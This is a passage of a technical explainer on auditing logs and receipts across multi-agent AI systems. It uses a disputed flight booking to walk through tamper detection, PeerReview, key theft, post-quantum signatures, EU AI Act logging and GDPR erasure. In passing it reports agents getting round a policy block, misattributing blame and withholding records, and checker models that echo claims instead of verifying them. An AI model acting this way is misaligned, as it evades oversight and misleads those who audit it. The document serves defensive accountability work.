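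Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by replaying recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the programs that forwarded the logs. On average, 6.8% of the actions in a run reached no log. Theodoro compared the surviving logs with the final state of the agents' environment, such as changed files and sent messages. The resulting 95% range for the total contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, which doesn't clearly meet the study's 90% target. Without the final state, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because both logs tended to lose the same actions.

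Counting gaps in sequence numbers worked better than capture-recapture when one gateway numbered every action and the logs lost records independently. But in a simulation where 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, the range from the sequence numbers contained the true value in 0.2% of trials, compared with 92.6% for capture-recapture.

Capture-recapture fails if the logs are more likely to lose some actions than others. When Theodoro made losses 20% more likely for actions that left no trace in the final state, the range was right in only a fifth to a quarter of trials, and nothing in the result signalled a problem. B's operator would withhold r4 because of its contents, so the method is a poor defence against deliberate omission. It also estimates how many records are missing without identifying them. It is more useful for judging how complete a large collection of logs is than for investigating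 one booking.

### Actions that leave no receipt

Some actions never reach an outside service that would record them. For example, B could pass the traveller's details to another program on its operator's own machine. B could also avoid the services that issue receipts, which Figuera calls the suppression attack. A user who finds no receipts can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted somewhere else.

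Figuera suggests heartbeats as a partial remedy but has not built them. The agent's token would name services that must issue a signed receipt every few seconds, even if the agent hasn't called them. A heartbeat that arrives shows that the service was running and its receipts could get through. If heartbeats stop during a session, somebody may be suppressing receipts, although an ordinary outage would look the same.

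B's operator could also drop the heartbeats if they pass through its network, so Figuera proposes sending some directly to the user. Including in each heartbeat the number of calls received since the last one would help the user notice missing receipts from the named services, but wouldn't reveal calls to any other service.

Forcing all of B's network traffic through one gateway would cover more destinations. The gateway could record every outgoing connection, but not what B does on its own machine, and it couldn't read encrypted messages without the keys. It might also log many of the agent's actions as one call. In one of Theodoro's experiments, agents performed 86% of their 1,283 actions through a tool that ran whole scripts, and the gateway logged each script as a single call.

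A forced route also covers only the machines connected to it. If an employee of the booking agency had phoned the airline to order the business-class seat, the gateway would have recorded nothing, and the auditor would need the airline's record of the call.

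## Auditing a report that spans many agents

Suppose the refund claim goes to an auditor whom the user and all three operators accept. The auditor receives records r0 to r7 and a report that blames the airline's agent. The auditor must determine whether anyone altered the records and whether the records support the report's conclusion.

The auditor should write down what would count as an answer before reading the records, because an auditor who decides this afterwards may accept whatever evidence the records happen to contain. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records with a named writer for each, and the decision rule. "The airline made a mistake" specifies none of them. A checkable version is "B's order to C for booking trip-17 stayed within the authority that A gave B in r1".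 Checking it requires r1 from A's operator, r4 from B's operator, and evidence of the order from C's operator or another firm.

### The procedure

1. Get keys and anchors from sources other than the suspect. B's public key should come from the key registry, and the anchored hashes from the service that received them. B's operator could otherwise supply a key and a hash that fit the edited log.
2. Check every signature and recompute every hash chain.
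3. Check the records against the anchors, using inclusion and consistency proofs where a shared log exists, and compare tree heads with other readers.
4. Rebuild the delegation graph. Collect every record marked `trip-17` from the three operators, follow the parent references from r5 back to r0, and check the signatures on edges between operators.
5. Look for gaps, such as missing numbers, parents that nobody supplied, and delegations without a result.
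6. Compare the two accounts of every edge.
7. Test whether the report's conclusion follows from the records.

For the flight, step 6 involves three comparisons.

| Edge | Accounts to compare | What the auditor wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| User and A | The user's own copy of the request, and r0 | Whether A's operator recorded "economy" correctly |
| A and B | r1, and the copy that B received | Whether both firms recorded the same authority |
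| B and C | r4, and C's evidence of the order | Whether C received the order that B recorded |

Comparing B's records with B1's adds little, because one operator writes both.

Each step relies on the ones before it. For example, comparing r4 with C's evidence is of little use if the auditor took both firms' keys from B. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes a verifier that reports the first check a set of evidence fails, which helps explain why the evidence is insufficient. An auditor should still run the remaining steps, since finding an edited record doesn't rule out a missing one elsewhere.

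The same paper says that different disputes need different evidence. If C's operator denies receiving an order, the auditor needs a receipt signed by C, because a log entry doesn't show that a message arrived. If A's operator denies delegating the booking, the auditor needs the chain of permissions.

Nobody seems to have demonstrated the whole procedure on a deployed system. Nian and colleagues tested tools they had developed for separate parts of an audit, and they list the lack of an end-to-end audit as a limitation.

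### Four ways to edit r4

How far the edited r4 gets through these steps depends on how B's operator went about it.

| What B's operator does | Where the edit surfaces |
|---|---|
| (a) Changes r4 and leaves the stored hashes alone | Step 2, because the chain breaks at r4 |
| (b) Changes r4 and rebuilds and re-signs the chain, after an anchor at 15:00 | Step 3, because the new h6′ differs from the anchored h6 |
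| (c) Rebuilds the chain before any anchor exists | Step 6, if C has evidence of the order, or step 4, if both firms signed the edge |
| (d) Does the same as in (c), and C's operator supports the false story | Possibly nowhere |

In case (b), the auditor can also recover the original wording. If changing "economy" back to "business" and recomputing the chain produces the anchored h6, then r4 contained "business" at 15:00.

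In case (c), the result depends on what C kept. If C kept nothing, the auditor has only the two firms' conflicting accounts. C's own receipt would contradict r4′ but could also be false. An order signed with B's key would settle the matter.

Case (d) requires C's operator to have a motive for lying, such as keeping the booking agency's business. The operator might then sign a statement that it received an economy order and issued the wrong ticket by mistake. The two accounts would then agree and lead to the false conclusion. The auditor could still expose it with a copy that neither firm controls, such as the model provider's copy of B's reply or a receipt that C published before the firms made their arrangement. An anchor from before the edit would also expose it.

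These cases also show how little a log's format reveals about its reliability. Nian and colleagues grade integrity protection on a scale:

- Level 0: no protection;
- Level 1: append-only;
- Level 2: hash-chained;
- Level 3: signed.

In cases (b) to (d), B's operator rewrites the log, but the rebuilt log is chained and signed, so it would still earn the highest grade.

### What a failed check suggests

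Most failed checks have at least one explanation that involves no dishonesty.

| Failed check | What it suggests | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A signature doesn't verify | Somebody changed the record or used another key | The operator rotated its keys and the registry lists only the new one, or the two firms convert records to bytes differently |
| A hash chain breaks | Somebody edited, removed or inserted a record | A crash, damaged storage or a lawful deletion |
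| A log doesn't match its anchor | Somebody rewrote the log after depositing the anchor | The auditor received a different export, or the wrong part of the log |
| Timestamps are out of order | Somebody reordered or backdated records | Clock drift, batching or slow delivery |
| A number is missing | Somebody withheld a record | The logging software dropped it |
| Only one party recorded a message | One party invented it or the other hid it | The network lost the message, or the recipient's software failed to log it |
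| An action appears twice | Somebody invented the second one | The agent retried after a timeout |
| Two accounts of an order differ | At least one is false | They describe different attempts |

The last explanation could apply to the flight. Suppose C rejected an economy order because those seats had sold out, and B then tried business class. If B's harness logged only the first attempt and C's operator only the second, the accounts would differ although both were true. B would still have exceeded its authority, but nobody would have altered a record. Nian and colleagues note that agent logs rarely show retries, approvals and hand-overs as separate phases. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a human's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent acted normally or got around the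 policy.

Key rotation can make genuine records look forged. Liu and Yu's prototype has no procedure for it, so a verifier whose registry held only B's new key would reject B's older records. Inaccurate clocks can also mislead a verifier. If C's runs five minutes slow, C may seem to have issued the ticket before B ordered it. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, therefore rely on references from each event to its cause, and warn that records' arrival times do not establish their order.

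Innocent faults usually affect more records than a deliberate edit does. A slow clock shifts every timestamp from the same machine. A key rotation affects every record signed before a certain date. Software that drops records, as SWE-agent did in Dai and colleagues' tests, also drops them from undisputed tasks. If the only bad record in B's log is the one that determines who pays, an innocent fault is less plausible. The auditor can check for a wider fault by asking for records of other bookings from the same day.

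A missing reply may also mean that no request was sent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a run in which a coordinating agent blamed a delay on four other functions that had issued no records. One of these was the marketing agent, but none of the run's four messages had gone to it. In another run, two agents investigating a security incident had conflicting records. One agent withheld the database row that would have let them reconcile the records, so a fault in the log-forwarding software remained a possible explanation.

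### Turning a contradiction into proof

If two signed accounts describe the same message differently, at least one is wrong, but the mismatch does not show which. To find out, the auditor needs either an account from someone with no stake in the outcome or a record that one of the parties signed before the dispute and now contradicts.

Signed commitments of this kind are the basis of a system that Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built for networks whose machines belong to different organisations. Every machine keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and commits itself to that log in each message. If A, B and C used it, B's order would travel like this:

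1. B's machine logs the order as entry 4 and computes h4 from h3 and the entry.
2. It sends C the order, h3 and an authenticator, which is a signature over the entry number and its hash, Sig_B(4, h4).
3. C's machine computes h4 from the order it received. If the signature doesn't match, it discards the message.
4. C's machine logs the order together with the authenticator, and returns an acknowledgement with an authenticator for its own log.

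B can't send a business-class order and log an economy one, because C's calculation in step 3 would fail. If B's operator later edits r4 and rebuilds the chain, the auditor asks for the log up to entry 4 and gets h4′, but C has B's signature on h4. Together they prove that B tampered with its log, and anyone with B's public key can check the proof. An honest B is safe from false accusation because C can't forge an authenticator.

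B's operator could try keeping one log for A and another for C. PeerReview assigns each machine witnesses who, unlike those of a transparency log, read and audit the machine's whole log. Everyone who receives one of B's authenticators forwards it to B's witnesses. The witnesses take the authenticators with the lowest and highest entry numbers and ask B for every log entry in between. The entries B returns will match all the authenticators if it kept a single honest log, but not if it kept two that diverge.

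PeerReview calls a machine "exposed" when there is proof that it misbehaved and "suspected" when it has not answered a challenge. The suspicion ends when the machine answers, which protects machines that are slow or have lost their connection.

The guarantees rest on six assumptions, some of which are doubtful for agents.

| Assumption | In the flight case |
|---|---|
| The same inputs always produce the same outputs | B's language model may break this |
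| Messages between honest machines eventually arrive if resent | Reasonable for firms that stay online |
| The hash function is secure | Reasonable with SHA-256 |
| Each machine has a key tied to one identity, and nobody can forge an honest machine's signature | Fails if somebody steals the key |
| Witnesses have a reference copy of the machine's software | B's operator would have to share its agent's code |
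| The machine or at least one of its witnesses is honest | Fails if B's operator chooses all the witnesses and they collude |

PeerReview needs the first assumption because its witnesses also check behaviour. They feed the logged inputs into the reference software and compare its outputs with the log. With a language model, a byte-by-byte comparison can fail even if everybody is honest, because a model set to vary its answers may give a different but equally suitable reply the second time (*AGNT2*, 2026). Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, got exact repetitions from openly available models, but only with fixed software and one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. For models behind a company's interface, they could offer only statistical agreement over repeated runs.

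Comparing logs and authenticators doesn't require rerunning anything, so it would work unchanged for agents. For the behavioural check, Haeberlen and colleagues suggest comparing the log with a written specification where one exists. The auditor can check whether the cabin in r4 was within the authority in r1 without predicting what B's model would write.

PeerReview detects only faults that affect a message reaching an honest machine. If B and C are both dishonest, A may receive only correct messages and have no fault to detect, which is case (d). PeerReview also cannot verify what a machine reports about the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale.

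### Operators who don't cooperate

An auditor from outside the three firms can ask for records but may be unable to compel anyone to supply them. Haeberlen and colleagues observe in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that organisations with conflicting interests, such as competitors, may be reluctant to share information. A request for only the trip-17 records, and proofs that they belong to the anchored log, is harder to refuse than a request for every record, which would include other customers' bookings.

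If B's operator still withholds r4, PeerReview's "suspected" is the right label. The auditor can report that C's authenticator shows the operator once had the record, and that the operator did not produce it. In PeerReview, honest machines stop dealing with a suspected machine until it answers. A's and C's operators could write a similar rule into their contracts with B's operator.

They could also have B send its evidence earlier. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, each agent can send its records to the other's store while the two interact, over their existing connection. A's operator would then hold B's records before anyone had a reason to withhold them. B may have sent false records, but its operator can no longer change them unnoticed.

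Li and Xia discuss a case in which a customer's system records that it blocked an action, while the provider's system records that the action took effect. They conclude that neither firm's log can settle the conflict. They propose that the firms agree, before any incident, on a verifier, the policy versions that apply, and an adjudicator for conflicts that technical checks can't resolve. They illustrate the design with worked scenarios but have not tested it.

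Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several firms could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the full record. For cases where no logs survive, they tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing, so that an auditor with the right keys can tell which agent wrote which part of a text. It correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the words or word fragments in teams of four to six agents. The method might show that B wrote the booking summary the user received, but it would not show what B ordered.

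### From the records to a conclusion

Step 7 can fail even if every record is genuine. With the true r4, the first record outside A's authority is B's order, so the report's claim about the airline doesn't follow. But that doesn't clear everybody else. If C had agreed to check the customer's limits before issuing a ticket, C also failed.

Du and Chen's Audita is a method for such cases. It sorts the evidence into certified, suspect and missing records, and bases its attribution on the certified ones. Deleting a record therefore produces a marked uncertainty instead of an acquittal. For each party, Audita then asks separately what duty it had, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach affected the outcome, and what harm resulted. It grades causal responsibility as

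ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where X is a smallest set of messages whose change would have prevented the outcome, given that the messages in W stay as they were. If correcting r4 alone would have prevented the business-class ticket, B's order gets a grade of 1. If A had separately sent C a business-class order that was sufficient by itself, the two orders would get ½ each.

In three sets of failures from a pipeline of language-model agents solving mathematics problems, 95% to 98% of the failures had joint causes, usually an agent that made an error and another that had a duty to catch it. When Du and Chen used language models to judge simulated accidents without a culprit, the models named one every time, although the prompt offered "none" as an answer. Audita named nobody in 300 such cases. However, the benchmark's correct answers came from the same theory of causation that Audita uses, so its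 perfect scores mainly confirm that it works as designed. Audita also assumes that nobody steals a key and that agents influence each other only through recorded messages.

An auditor who uses a language model for step 7 should therefore treat its answer as a draft. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which models assigned to check other agents' work repeat those agents' claims instead of checking them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) recommends using ordinary software to produce the evidence and a model only to sort it and draft findings. A human then reads the cited records before signing off. A human who read only the model's summary would be relying on the model they are supposed to check.

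### Checking thousands of reports

A regulator or insurer may have to check far more reports than it can examine individually. If a share p of the records is altered and the auditor examines n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one alteration is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of records are altered and an auditor examines 300 at random, the chance of detecting at least one altered record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes the check never misses an altered record. If it catches only 49% of them, the chance drops to 77%, and the auditor needs to examine about 610 records to get back to 95%.

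Random sampling works poorly against rare edits. If B's operator altered one record out of 10,000, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to examine 9,500. Somebody who edits a log for gain will choose the record that matters, so the auditor should examine every disputed booking and every order outside its stated authority, and sample the rest at random. The operator should also deposit a hash of the complete log before learning which records the auditor has chosen, because otherwise it can restore the original versions of those records.

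PeerReview has a similar tradeoff between certainty and effort. In a network of 1,000 machines of which up to 100 are dishonest, each machine needs 100 witnesses to guarantee that the machine or at least one witness is honest. If the network picks six witnesses at random for each machine, the chance that all six are dishonest is about one in a million for any given machine, and the chance that this happens to at least one machine in the network is about 0.1%.

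False alarms are a larger problem than missed edits when few reports are altered. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the single reader that best distinguished altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 reports were altered, it would miss about 51 altered reports and wrongly flag about 495 clean ones.

| | Altered | Clean | Total |
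|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 495 | 544 |
| Not flagged | 51 | 9,405 | 9,456 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 49 of the 544 alarms, or 9%, are correct. The same reader is more useful on disputed reports. If one in five of those were altered, 71% of its alarms would be correct.

Comparing two independent accounts works better, though it is unclear by how much. It caught 97% of alterations in the main GPT-5.5 test, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%. If one report in 100 were altered, 22% of its alarms would be correct at that false-alarm rate, and 91% would be correct at a rate of 0.1%. An alarm from either method is a good reason to run the full procedure on a report, but not to accuse anyone.

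### Wording the finding

Zhao proposes three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted and undecidable. One authenticated order for business class is enough to contradict the claim that B kept to its authority on this booking. To support a claim that B kept to its authority all month, the auditor would need evidence that they have every order from that month and that each one complied.

An auditor who marks a question "undecidable" should name the record that would have settled it. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, an email has no matching permission, but the permission log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. Reporting a violation would be an error, because the permission may have existed. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a finding about record-keeping. A single missing field can also make a question undecidable. Nian and colleagues point out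 that if a policy depends on a field the log doesn't include, no number of other entries will show whether the agent complied. For example, if B's harness recorded orders without the cabin, no signature on r4 could help the user.

A finding should also name the key or account, and name a person only if other evidence identifies one. In another of Zhao's cases, an agent's chat interface logged that a user had confirmed an email. The auditor may report a confirmation under that user's account, but the log entry doesn't establish what the user understood or intended.

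In case (b), a careful finding would be, "r4 contained 'business' at 15:00. Somebody who could use B's signing key changed it later. The records do not show who." In case (c), if C kept no signed order, it would be, "B's and C's accounts of the order conflict, and a copy signed with B's key would have settled which is right." In case (d), the auditor has no conflict to report but still should not write that the airline made the mistake. The auditor can say only that B's and C's records agree on an economy order, and that no record from outside the two firms was available to confirm it.

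## Keeping a report checkable for years

A refund dispute can take years to reach a court. By then, somebody may have stolen one of the signing keys, the signature algorithm may have become easier to break, or the passenger may have had their personal details erased. Any of these can leave an auditor unable to rely on a record that was once easy to verify, even if nobody tampered with it.

### Stolen and retired keys

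Someone who steals a signing key can backdate forged records, because the signer chooses the date. Suppose B ordered the ticket on 1 June and a thief steals C's key on 10 June. The thief can sign a false receipt dated 1 June, and its signature will verify like a genuine one. An auditor who accepts everything dated before the theft will accept the forgery, but rejecting everything signed with the stolen key would also discard C's genuine receipt for the business-class order.

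Sello, the protocol for receipts from called services, avoids relying on the signer's clock. Figuera uses the time at which the transparency log added the receipt, which the holder of a stolen key can't backdate. The key registry lists each revoked key with a time, `revoked_at`. A receipt signed with a revoked key is invalid if

log time ≥ `revoked_at`.

Suppose the registry lists C's key as revoked from 15 June.

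| Receipt | Date C or the thief wrote | Log time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, for B's order | 1 June | 1 June | Accepted |
| Forged soon after the theft | 1 June | 12 June | Accepted, wrongly |
| Forged later | 1 June | 20 June | Rejected |
| Genuine, but submitted late | 14 June | 16 June | Rejected, wrongly |

Figuera acknowledges the gap between a key's theft and its revocation. Only a new key for every call would close that gap, but an auditor can narrow it by comparing the date on a receipt with the date it was submitted. Services may submit receipts in the background, so a delay of minutes is normal, but a delay of eleven days needs an explanation.

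Moving `revoked_at` back to 10 June would exclude both forgeries, but also every genuine receipt from the following days. Backdating would also let a dishonest service disown receipts. For example, C's operator could disown the receipt for B's order by reporting that the theft happened on 31 May. The registry should therefore log its revocations too, so that an auditor can see whether C reported the theft before or after the refund claim.

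The log's operator could help the thief by assigning a false time to an entry. Log witnesses can limit this by dating their signatures. If they co-signed a tree head for 5,000 entries on 2 June, entry 5,001 can't have been in the log on 1 June.

Retiring a key is simpler. In Sello, a new key gets a new identifier and the old key stays in the registry, so older receipts still verify. Users may keep a copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, so someone checking a receipt on the day of a revocation may miss the revocation. The registry may no longer exist when an auditor checks the report five years later, so the report should include the relevant keys and revocations, with proof of when they were published.

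B's operator could also claim that a thief signed the original r4. A timestamp from 1 June helps to refute this only if it covers B's signature as well as the text. A timestamp on the text alone shows that somebody had written "business" by then, but not that B had signed it.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

A stolen key affects one signer, but a flaw in a signature algorithm can affect everyone who uses it. In the worst case, an attacker could compute private keys from the public keys in the registry.

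Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses don't immediately threaten the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. They don't name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

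Official statements from the preceding days add little technical detail. On 2 December, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other government offices confirmed that the discoveries affect cryptography in current use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day NIST (2026) reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them much faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observed that this assurance seemed to concern research Anthropic had already published, not the private findings. The companies' statement two days later covers the private findings too.

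The best public clue is an NSA advisory that tells organisations which algorithms to look for in their systems. The list includes the EdDSA family, which Ed25519 belongs to, and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which would include P-256. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves such as P-256 and Ed25519 are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, so Ed25519's absence from the approved list doesn't show that it is insecure.

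Valsorda thinks RSA, an older signature scheme, might serve as a temporary replacement. But Soghoian reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

If Valsorda is right, agent records are at risk, because Sello services sign receipts with Ed25519 and Sharif's Agent Audit Trail format specifies P-256 for its optional signatures. Nobody has publicly shown that either kind of signature can be forged, so an auditor shouldn't yet reject a record for using one. But the companies say the weaknesses have always existed, and somebody else may have found them earlier. So, unlike with a stolen key, there may be no date before which every signature is safe.

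More information may be slow to emerge. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the options under consideration include security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limits on how commercial AI users can search for cryptographic weaknesses.

### What still works if signatures fail

The parts of a report that depend only on hashes would survive a break in the signature scheme.

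| Part of the report | Depends on | If anyone can forge signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or inclusion proof, checked against an independently saved hash | Hashes | Still works |
| Signed record, delegation edge or receipt | Both | Reliable only with proof that it existed before the break |
| Signed tree head | Both | Same, unless the auditor has an independent copy of the root |
| Timestamp from an authority | Both | Somebody could forge one with any date |

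Hash functions can fail too. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, a predecessor of SHA-256. An attacker who can find such a pair, called a collision, could prepare two versions of r4 in advance, log one and later present the other. This wouldn't help B's operator if it logged an honest r4 and decided to edit it only after the complaint, because it would need a different record that matches a hash already fixed, which is much harder than choosing both records freely.

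### Renewing old timestamps

An archive can preserve old evidence by having it timestamped again before the old algorithms fail. RFC 4998, an IETF standard from 2007, describes two procedures. If only the signature scheme is weakening, the archive obtains a new timestamp on the old one, T1:

T2 = TS(H(T1))

Here TS means a timestamp made with a stronger signature scheme. If the hash function is weakening, the archive has to hash the record again with a new function, H′, together with the earlier timestamps:

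T3 = TS(H′(H′(r4) ‖ H′(T1, T2)))

Covering the old hash alone wouldn't be enough, because somebody might later find a different record that matches it.

Suppose r4 has a timestamp, T1, from 15:00 on 1 June 2026, signed with P-256. The archive adds a second timestamp, T2, in January 2027 and a third, T3, in 2035. An auditor in 2040 works backwards from T3, which shows that r4, T1 and T2 existed in 2035. If T2's algorithms were still secure in 2035, T2 shows that T1 existed in January 2027. T1 proves that r4 existed at 15:00 on 1 June 2026, provided that nobody could forge P-256 signatures before January 2027.

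If somebody could, renewal wouldn't repair T1, and the evidence would go back only to January 2027, seven months after B's operator edited r4 at 18:00 on 1 June. An independent copy of a log's root from 15:00 that day would be better evidence, because checking r4 against it requires only hashes.

Anyone with the record and its old timestamp can renew it, so A's operator doesn't need B's permission. One new timestamp on a root can cover millions of records if only the signature scheme is changing. Changing the hash function takes more work because the archive has to read every record again.

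### The size of post-quantum signatures

NIST's main post-quantum signature standard is ML-DSA. SLH-DSA is a slower alternative whose security rests entirely on hash functions.

| Signature scheme | Signature | Public key |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 32 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 1,952 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 2,592 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes |

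With ML-DSA-44 signatures, a Sello receipt would grow from 467 to 2,823 bytes. An agent making 10,000 calls would then produce about 28 MB of receipts a day instead of 4.7 MB. Replacing the encryption as well, for example with the post-quantum scheme ML-KEM-768, would add about another kilobyte to each receipt.

These sizes are manageable for one agent but add up to a lot of storage for a public log that serves millions. Operators can save space by signing a root that covers many records instead of signing each record. Tree heads and archive timestamps are few enough that even SLH-DSA would be practical for them. Receipts and delegation edges are harder to combine because different organisations sign them, often while a transaction is under way.

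### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A flight-booking agent would probably not count as high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
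| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control, generally for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | The same, for the logs under its control |

Article 12 requires the logs to help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. It prescribes detailed fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. Sharif's draft cites Article 12 as requiring logs to conform to recognised standards, but that wording comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal and is not in the adopted Act.

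None of the three articles requires hash chains, signatures or any other tamper-evidence, so an ordinary text file could satisfy their wording. Altering the file could still be illegal, because the Act provides for fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But without tamper-evidence, the authority might never notice the alteration.

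Six months is also a short time to keep evidence, since many contract claims can be brought years later. Operators that want to defend themselves against late claims have to keep records longer, as far as data protection law allows.

The original Act would have applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, which include recruitment and credit. EU legislators agreed a postponement in 2026, so the duties now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as lifts, from 2 August 2028. Sharif's August 2026 revision still gives the old date.

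Technical standards could add more specific requirements. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, was a Draft International Standard in 2025. Sharif maps the Agent Audit Trail format to ISO/IEC 24970 and to a European draft, prEN 18229-1. An operator that claims to follow either draft should name the version, because a draft can change before publication. A standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if it is a harmonised European standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, so following an ISO/IEC standard alone isn't enough.

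### Erasing content without breaking the chain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. The organisation may refuse while it needs the data for a legal claim or to meet a legal duty, so B's operator could keep r4 during the dispute. Afterwards it may have to erase the passenger's details.

If the operator deletes r4 from an ordinary hash chain, nobody can recompute h4. Sharif's format allows a placeholder, called a "tombstone", but it doesn't produce the original hash either, so the auditor has to trust the explanation for the break.

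The operator can avoid the break by storing the order separately and putting only its hash in the chain:

- d4 = H(order)
- h4 = H(h3, d4)

Erasing the order leaves d4 in place, and the chain still verifies. If the order must go in write-once storage, the operator can encrypt it before storing it and later destroy the key.

However, someone can still work out the order from d4 by hashing likely orders until one matches, as the auditor did earlier to recover the word "business". Personal data is often easy to guess. A nine-digit passport number has a billion possible values, and a computer testing ten million hashes per second would try them all in 100 seconds. If somebody can reasonably link the hash to a person in this way, the hash may count as personal data.

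Sharif's format has this problem because its `input_hash` and `output_hash` are SHA-256 hashes of the data itself. An optional "content fingerprint" is also a hash of the full content, made before any redaction. It lets an operator show after an erasure that the content once existed, but it also lets others test guesses about the content.

A salt prevents this. The operator generates a long random value, s4, for each order and computes

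d4 = H(s4 ‖ order).

An auditor who receives both the order and the salt can check them against d4. Once the operator has erased both, nobody can test guesses about the order, because they would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible with 128 random bits. Each record needs its own salt, because an auditor given a shared salt to check one record could use it to test guesses about the others.

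The operator can also protect each field separately:

d4 = H(H(s_a ‖ passenger), H(s_b ‖ flight), H(s_c ‖ cabin))

It can then erase the passenger's name and its salt but keep the cabin. An auditor could still verify that B ordered business class.

### What an auditor can no longer check

If B's operator erases the whole order, the auditor can still confirm that the chain contains an unaltered entry between r3 and r6, and perhaps that it was a tool call at 14:00. But the cabin detail is lost, so the auditor can't determine whether B stayed within its authority unless another firm has a copy of the order. C's receipt won't help by itself, because it contains only a hash of the order.

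A surviving copy at A's or C's operator can settle the matter only if its salt also survives or if the copy carries B's signature. A surviving copy may also mean that the erasure was incomplete. The archive can't hash erased content with a new function, so a match between a surviving copy and d4 will always depend on the old function.

B's operator could use a privacy request as an excuse to remove evidence, so an auditor should ask for a dated record of the request, the reason for granting it and the fields erased. An erasure on the evening of the refund claim needs more explanation than a routine deletion of all bookings from that year.

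### What delegation trails reveal

Erasing an order doesn't remove the information about who dealt with whom. If the same token hash appears in the readable headers of Sello receipts from an airline, a hotel and a clinic, an observer can tell that one customer used all three. Anyone who can connect the token to a person learns where that person travelled and perhaps why.

The services also reveal information about their businesses. A competitor could count C's receipts to estimate how many orders it gets from agents and when demand rises. In a delegation path, A's operator may learn which airline supplies the booking agency and how the agency divides its work among sub-agents. The records can also contain information about employees. Sharif recommends using a pseudonym or job title to record a person who overrides an agent, but the operator's staff records may still connect that label to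 a name.

Encryption may not protect the rest of a receipt forever. Sello encrypts receipts with X25519, which uses one of the 256-bit curves whose security Valsorda doubts. Anyone can copy a public log today and, if the encryption later fails, read the descriptions of the agent's actions and test guesses against the unsalted hashes of its orders. Moving to post-quantum encryption protects new receipts but not copies already made.

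Using a separate token for each service makes it harder to link one user's receipts to each other. The user then has to keep every token, because they cannot find a token's receipts without it. An auditor would also need all the tokens to reconstruct a trip, and could not tell from the log whether the user had handed over every one.
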